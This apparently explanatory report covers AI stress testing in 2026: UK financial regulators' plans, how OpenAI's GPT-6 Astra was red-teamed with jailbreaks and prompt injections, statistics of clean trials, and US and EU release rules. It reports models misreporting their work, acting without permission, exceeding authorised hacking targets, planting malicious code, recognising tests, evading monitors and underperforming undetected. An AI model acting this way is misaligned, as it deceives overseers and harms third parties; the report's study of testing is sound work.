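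Parliament pressed for more action in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* reported that the committee accused the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers, of a wait-and-see approach that risked "serious harm". More than three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, starting with market shocks. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the lawmakers that an AI market stress test would be valuable.

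The Bank replied on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected the "wait and see" label but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable tools for understanding AI. She did not promise a separate AI stress test. Instead, the Bank was studying how AI investment and adoption might turn out, so that its existing tests would cover a range of outcomes, and working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The FCA was less specific. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA described a "sandbox" where firms can experiment with AI, a review of how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s, and work on cyber resilience. The summary lists no commitment to a stress test.

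By late November, the Bank had turned part of its reply into a plan. Its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will look at how individual firms and the whole sector respond to an attack or breakdown and restore services such as payments. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank also scheduled a December 2026 exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once.

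A market-wide test is less certain. The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario examines how trouble spreads among banks, insurers and investors, instead of testing each firm alone. The current round, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies and is due to finish in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering AI turmoil as one option for the next round but had not decided.

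Ordinary tests of individual banks could miss the danger that worries the Bank of England most about AI in markets. Suppose fifty funds use similar AI agents to manage their investments. Each agent might pass a test on its own and sensibly sell when prices fall, but if all fifty sell at once, they can turn a small fall into a crash. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee recognised this danger in November, noting that harm could arise even when every system works as intended. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported the same month that Hall has warned of a related problem, that trading agents could collude.

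The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, to study how such agents behave together. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents built on language models decide how to divide a portfolio among investments. The researchers will compare them with simpler managers that follow fixed rules and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS announced the project in June, and it was still under way in November. The project has no pass mark, so it isn't yet a stress test, but it could help build the missing loss model for one kind of AI harm by showing how a price shock turns into a wave of selling.

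There is still some time to build one. The committee judged in November that the most important financial functions make only limited use of AI agents. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms that answered the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Breeden suggested in June that trading agents might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

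Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and one of the government's two "AI champions" for finance, has proposed testing the AI models themselves. The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* explains that each bank must currently run its own checks on the same few general-purpose models, most of them American. Under her plan, one independent body would test each model against a common British standard before banks built it into critical systems. The UK AI Security Institute was the most likely tester, and early talks with it had gone well, but the Bank of England and the government were still considering the idea.

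A common test would remove a lot of duplicated work and give banks a pass mark that the developers hadn't set themselves. The institute still couldn't block the release of a model that failed, but bank regulators could tell banks not to rely on that model for payments or lending. A developer that wanted banks as customers would then have a reason to fix it. Regulators may also gain more direct influence over the suppliers, because the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party", which brings the services it provides to financial firms under their oversight. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026, and in April the Treasury said it expected to make its first decisions within the year.

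## How is an AI model stress-tested before release, and what can the result prove?

A full stress test has seven steps. The testers choose a harm, choose a scenario, set the pass mark, get the model to show its full ability, attack its safeguards and have outsiders repeat the work. Somebody then decides whether to release the model and records the reasons. The testing of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how most of these steps work in practice, partly because the UK AI Security Institute also tested the model.

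Passing a stress test does not prove that a model is safe. A model that completes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail thousands of times a day in public use. If the model detected that it was being tested, its good behaviour in the trials is also weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Choosing the harm and fixing the pass mark

A test can find only the kinds of harm that its scenario makes possible. One harm to consumers is a chatbot making things worse for a distressed user over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public account of how the company tested the model, describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. To do well, the model has to notice the signs and calm the situation. OpenAI also ran mental-health tests with simulated users who deliberately make the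 conversation difficult.

For a catastrophic harm, the scenario might be an AI agent that breaks into well-defended computer systems by itself. OpenAI had a threshold for this in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. OpenAI says a model reaches the "Critical" level when it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them, given suitable tools but no step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI still released it because the company treats the level as a reason to strengthen its safeguards rather than a ban on release. Release therefore depends on whether the safeguards meet OpenAI's requirements.

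For the distressed user, the card instead mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports that Astra did as well or better across its safety evaluations. A comparison can catch a decline, but it can't show that either model is good enough. If the old model mishandled 10% of the hardest conversations and the new one mishandles 8%, somebody still has to decide whether 8% is tolerable. A proper pass mark for Wren would be a number set before the test, such as no more than one harmful reply in 1,000 conversations with simulated suicidal users.

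In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want operators to remain able to roll back or shut down a system. For harms that occur often and spread quickly, they prioritize a prompt response. This division makes sense for rare catastrophes, but distressed users need both testing before release and a prompt response, because the response may come too late for the first person harmed.

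### Drawing out the model's ability and attacking its safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks for help with a cyberattack may learn only that the model refuses. To find out what the model can do, testers switch off the safeguards and give it tools and time. OpenAI tested Astra this way on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% and 30.3%.

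Those numbers could be too high if the model had read about the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built another version of ExploitBench from flaws that had become known in the previous three months, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Scores can also be too low, because a model that refuses a task can look like one that can't do it. On some dangerous subjects, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability.

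With the distressed user, testers want to draw out the model's worst behaviour instead of its best. OpenAI built its hardest test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them without the model's usual protections. It then reran the self-harm and violence conversations after adding back the protection that combines warning signs from several conversations.

Testers next attack the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its refusals. OpenAI used other AI models to write jailbreaks about biology, violence and hacking. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, because otherwise Astra might have passed by learning to recognise a few particular tricks.

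A harder test lets the attacker read each answer and change its approach. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much better measure than the average, as another OpenAI result shows. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%, so attackers' success rate fell about 18-fold, to 0.21%. But if each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 330 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

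### Outsiders, the release decision and the record

Outsiders repeat the work because the company may have missed something or tested its own model too leniently. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried prompt injections on Astra. According to the card, the independent evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute also ran alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The institute also studied how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

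The institute's own cyber tests show what a second tester can add. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, some of which tried to set up false identities online or slip harmful code into open-source software. A tester who recorded only whether each model completed its hacking task would have missed all of these actions.

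After testing, a company can restrict a model's release instead of simply approving or refusing it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations, planned wider access within days, and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

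The system card is the record of the testing, and its change log is one of its more useful parts. On 9 September, OpenAI added explanations of how some alignment tests related to Astra's training. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the launch, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had configured the earlier run wrongly. Readers could not have spotted either change if OpenAI had replaced the file without logging the changes. A good record would also state the pass mark, the number of trials and failures, and who approved the release despite any remaining failures.

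### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

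After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that has 100 million similar conversations a day could therefore fail 30,000 times a day and still be consistent with that result. The true rate might be zero, but a model with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would pass the test without a failure about one time in 20.

The bound shrinks slowly as trials are added. To show with the same confidence that the chatbot fails no more than once a day, the testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, equal to three full days of its public traffic. One failure in 10,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. Wren gave a usable poison recipe to 2 of 1,000 simulated users, a rate of 0.2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

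A score of 0% means little without the number of trials. In one new test, OpenAI found that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of trials. The true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10% if there were 30 trials, or 0.1% if there were 3,000. OpenAI acknowledges in its change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Testers can't rule out the rarest catastrophes by counting failures. To show that a model helps somebody start a pandemic in no more than one conversation in a billion, they would need three billion trials without a failure, so they measure the model's ability instead. If experts can't get useful help from a model with its safeguards off, it matters much less how often the model would agree to help. Once a model does have the ability, as Astra does with hacking, that argument no longer applies, and the company has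 to rely on safeguards, which it can only test by attacking them.

### Why real use is worse than the sum suggests

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, and AI trials rarely are. Testers often write a modest number of scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose they write 100 conversations with a distressed user and run each 100 times, for 10,000 trials. If the model's success depends entirely on the scenario, the repeats add no information, and the testers effectively have 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%.

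Usually the repeats add something. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they estimate an effective number of trials:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 repeats and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 trials give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.03% to roughly 1.5%, or 1.5 million conversations a day. Writing more scenarios therefore helps far more than running the old ones again. This calculation is an approximation, and testers who see no failures can't estimate ρ from that run. They would have to use an estimate from an earlier model that did fail.

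Users also differ from testers, but even a test that matched public traffic exactly could miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.1% of them are long ones with a severely distressed person, and the chatbot handles 5% of those badly. That is 5,000 bad conversations a day. A representative sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten of these long ones. The chance that all ten go well is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the test would probably miss the problem.

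Stress testers address this by running many more dangerous conversations than a random sample would contain, which also makes the results look worse than they would in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult conversations don't represent average traffic. Finding no failures in 10,000 hard cases is much better evidence of safety than finding none in 10,000 polite ones, provided the testers thought of the right hard cases.

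No calculation from test data can predict the jump in failure rate that attackers can cause after a model's release. A tester stops when the budget runs out, but thousands of users may keep looking for a way past a safeguard, and the first to succeed can post it online. The failure rate then jumps because every copy of the model has the same weakness.

### Which results changed a release

Test results had quite different effects on OpenAI's decisions in 2026. In March the company indefinitely postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reported that the feature's age checks had unacceptable error rates and that advisers feared it could become a "suicide coach". The measured failure mattered in this consumer case, but investors and strategy also influenced the decision.

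In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after tests, saying that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi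 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of its own tests, shortly before the planned launch, which Zeff called rare. The decision may have been easier than it looks, because OpenAI had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. A company whose only new model failed a test would face a harder choice.

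Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although its tests had also found problems with that model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the system card, reports that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests it refuses. OpenAI also found that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. This resembles the dishonesty that was one reason OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have been milder. To judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both, an outsider would need the limit and each model's score against it.

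### A fault that testing missed

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability "High", one level below "Critical", and described safeguards that the company considered sufficient. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time.

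Most likely, nobody found this earlier because nobody had run the scenario. Too few trials can't explain it, because a model that oversteps in 48% of trials has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in five. The testers had looked closely at whether the model could hack, but much less closely at what it would do when it couldn't finish a task honestly, so even a thousand more trials of the old kind would probably have missed it.

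Astra's 0% on the same test is encouraging, but it partly reflects that OpenAI already knew it had to fix this problem. When a developer trains a model to avoid a known fault and then tests for that fault, a clean result shows that the repair worked, but it is weaker evidence about faults the developer hasn't found yet. The best check would be a scenario that the people who trained the model have never seen.

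### Models that recognise a test

Stress testing relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. This is now in doubt, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. *'I think you're testing me'* (Fortune, 2025) reported that such remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

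A year later, the problem of models recognising tests was worse. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about GPT-6 Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI then found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that later versions will always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course.

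The effect on the 3/n rule is easy to work out. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the trials and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other n(1 − r) trials provide evidence about real use, so the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − r)). For 10,000 clean trials:

| Share of trials the model recognises | Trials that still count | Upper bound on failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
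| 13% | 8,700 | about 3.4 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | none |

At the 2025 recognition rate (r), models' ability to recognise tests weakened the results only slightly. At 90% it weakens them seriously, and at 100% the test places no limit on failures in use. These figures assume the worst case, because a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. Testers also can't determine r from the transcripts alone, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

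One way to address test recognition is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but OpenAI still lists test recognition among the limits on what its alignment results show. Developers can also keep monitoring a model after release, and OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools for outside customers. But when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes do so, and it could also underperform in tests without detection.

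If a model recognises that it is being tested, this casts much more doubt on good results than on bad ones. A model can hide an ability, but it can't fake one it lacks. Astra's high scores on new hacking problems show that it can hack, whether or not it recognised the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% is still evidence of a fault. A regulator should therefore give much more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

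### Companies that mark their own work

OpenAI wrote the thresholds for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. The company has an obvious interest in a pass, but it can fail its own model, as it did with Astra. Outside testers help, but they need enough access and time to disagree with the company. Their independence also matters less if the company can ignore their findings. Apollo's verdict on Astra was about as unfavourable as an evaluator can give without finding actual misconduct, and OpenAI still released the model.

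Even independent testers have no settled method. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 of "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and listed testing before release among the subjects outsiders lacked information about. Publishing the number of scenarios, the number of repeats and the pass mark would fix part of this with little effort, without giving away the test questions.

Competition makes it riskier to let companies test their own models, because they can also change the standard for passing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will continue to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds. Some revision is necessary, since a test is no longer useful once models score 100% on it. But a company that falls behind a rival may relax a limit in order to catch up and justify the change on technical grounds.

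So far, the best-documented change at OpenAI has been toward stricter standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company paused some work on models in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large paused training run under stricter requirements. This is evidence against the claim that competition always lowers standards. It also shows that a careful company can lose ground to competitors, because nothing obliged Anthropic to wait. A sensible precaution would be to date every version of a pass mark and judge each model by the version in force when its tests began. A company could still change its rules, but the changes wouldn't apply to models already being tested.

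### Tests that do harm

A test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The UK institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions that models took during tests. Axios reported that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project threatens people who never agreed to take part in the test.

This is a good reason to contain tests properly, but not to skip them. A model that does this under observation, with staff ready to stop it, would probably do more damage after release. OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also began monitoring Astra inside the company, with alerts to staff who can stop the work.

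Consumer tests are easier to make safe than hacking tests. A simulated user can express despair all night without anyone getting hurt, which is a strong reason to use one instead of a real patient. Hacking tests are harder because containment can make them less realistic. An agent on a sealed network can't attack a stranger, but the network may look artificial and help the model recognise the test. Testers can reduce this problem by building more convincing copies of real systems. For the most capable agents, they should accept some loss of realism rather than connect a test to the open internet.

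## Who can require a review before release, and can it stop one?

No American law written for AI lets an authority stop a release because a model did badly in a test. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety plans, and the federal government tests models that developers volunteer. The European Commission can order changes to a model or take it off the market, but it doesn't approve models before launch. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the strongest American action so far, using export controls rather than an AI law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

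| Regime | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Deadline | Penalty | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Report due by release | Up to $1 million per violation | No power to stop the release |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, though the regulator can add rules | The developer | Report due by release | $1 million, then up to $3 million | No power to stop the release |
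| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer, with an outside audit of compliance | Much as in California | Civil penalties | No power to stop the release |
| US voluntary framework | The government, in secret | The government | Up to 30 days' access before release to other partners | None in the order | No power to stop the release |
| EU AI Act | The Act, with detail from the developer | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Before launch and afterwards | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission can order changes, restrict or recall |

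### Reading the company's plan

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the text AGORA reproduces, the framework must describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The company decides what those descriptions contain, so it could probably satisfy the law while setting a high threshold for dangerous capabilities and giving outside evaluators a small role, as long as it published both choices.

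The duty to comply gives the plan some force. If the makers of Wren, the imaginary chatbot, promise to delay a launch after a single failed test and then launch anyway, they break the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large, and delaying a launch could easily cost more.

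The company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so it could relax a limit, release the model the next day and publish the change and the reason four weeks later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by release day, and it could not mislead the public about whether it was following the framework.

New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law, after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. One addition requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is closer to registration than to a licence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the statement lists names,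 addresses, owners and contacts, and that a company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. The department's power to write further rules "as needed" may matter more, because California's agency has no equally broad power. The department could use it to specify what a framework must contain, but a rule that blocked releases would probably be challenged in court.

Illinois added an independent audit requirement for large developers, which advocates had sought without success in both earlier states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois also requires companies to provide an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, update the employee monthly and give directors quarterly summaries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees may know about a weakness that the published plan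 omits.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason to begin by requiring published plans but a weaker reason to require nothing more, since a California official who reads an alarming plan can do little except wait for the company to break it.

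### Testing the model if the company agrees

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. Just Security reports that Trump pulled a draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with Chinese ones.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days therefore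 end at this limited release, which may come before the public launch.

The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a chatbot that gave out poison recipes could pass them all. The order also sets no pass mark for release and no penalty, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another Just Security article argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed preclearance without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Although the process is voluntary, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) saw a significant administrative structure behind it, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window.

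The same month, OpenAI proposed a blueprint for a federal law that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the center could not block a model's release, and that a developer could release a model if the center missed its evaluation deadline. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined and would have the center develop some of its methods with the companies whose models it would evaluate.

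The effect of a compulsory test without a veto depends on what follows a bad result. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that ignored a bad result could lose access to government contracts or face liability for severe harm, and it would have to explain publicly why the remaining risk was acceptable. That might be enough to restrain a company with a reputation to protect, but it would have much less effect on one that was losing to a rival and thought a single strong launch could save it.

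Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. It could give developers the common pass mark they lack, but it could stop a release only if its verdict were binding by law or under a contract that companies could not easily leave.

### Ordering changes in Europe

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the serious risks they find, and protect the weights. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before launch. They don't have to wait for an answer before releasing it.

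The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model directly or through outside experts. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

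Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

These powers work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the company can switch it off or repair it for everyone at once. They are much less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, so the Commission would have to act before such a model is released, using whatever evidence it had gathered by then.

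### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even when that person is in the United States. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality, and it instead switched both models off for everyone.

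Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some hacking-related tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic suggested that the matter might be a "misunderstanding", according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process.

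The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a standard too vague for other developers to test their own models against.

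On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners it had told the government about. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, the government cleared a broad launch. In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump's order had called for but declined to publish it.

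Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes these events in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. He therefore calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Because of the secrecy, outsiders are unsure which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a company that joins may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

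People with quite different politics reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as involuntary preapproval, and its author saw the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. Axios' *AI+ Government* used the phrase "shadow AI policy".

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight. It is harder to say whether the practice has continued, because two cases in one month are little evidence and the rules are secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for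 information about the framework.

### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to stop a release. In June 2026 he published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside a company framework modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator. As Khan describes the plan, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. In aviation, the burden is on the manufacturer to show that a new type of aircraft meets published standards before airlines can carry passengers in it.

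On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to an account in The Next Web that month, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

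Suppose a test shows that Wren can help a novice make a dangerous virus, but nobody knows whether any user intends to. Under aviation-style certification, failing that test could alone keep Wren off the market. Government lawyers acting under the draft bill would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, even though the test measured only Wren's ability.

California legislators proposed to go further on 7 December. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The summary published by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), gives these main provisions for review:

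- Developers would assess catastrophic risks before they use a model internally as well as before they release it.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, which the bill defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

Those orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It is less clear how early the office could act. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the state could shut models down "if the risks are too high", but her summary describes orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. If the office has to wait for an incident, it could mainly halt models after something goes wrong rather than block their release in advance.

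The bill's duty to assess a model before internal use would close a gap left by rules that apply only to releases. Such rules would not cover what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as a catastrophic risk.

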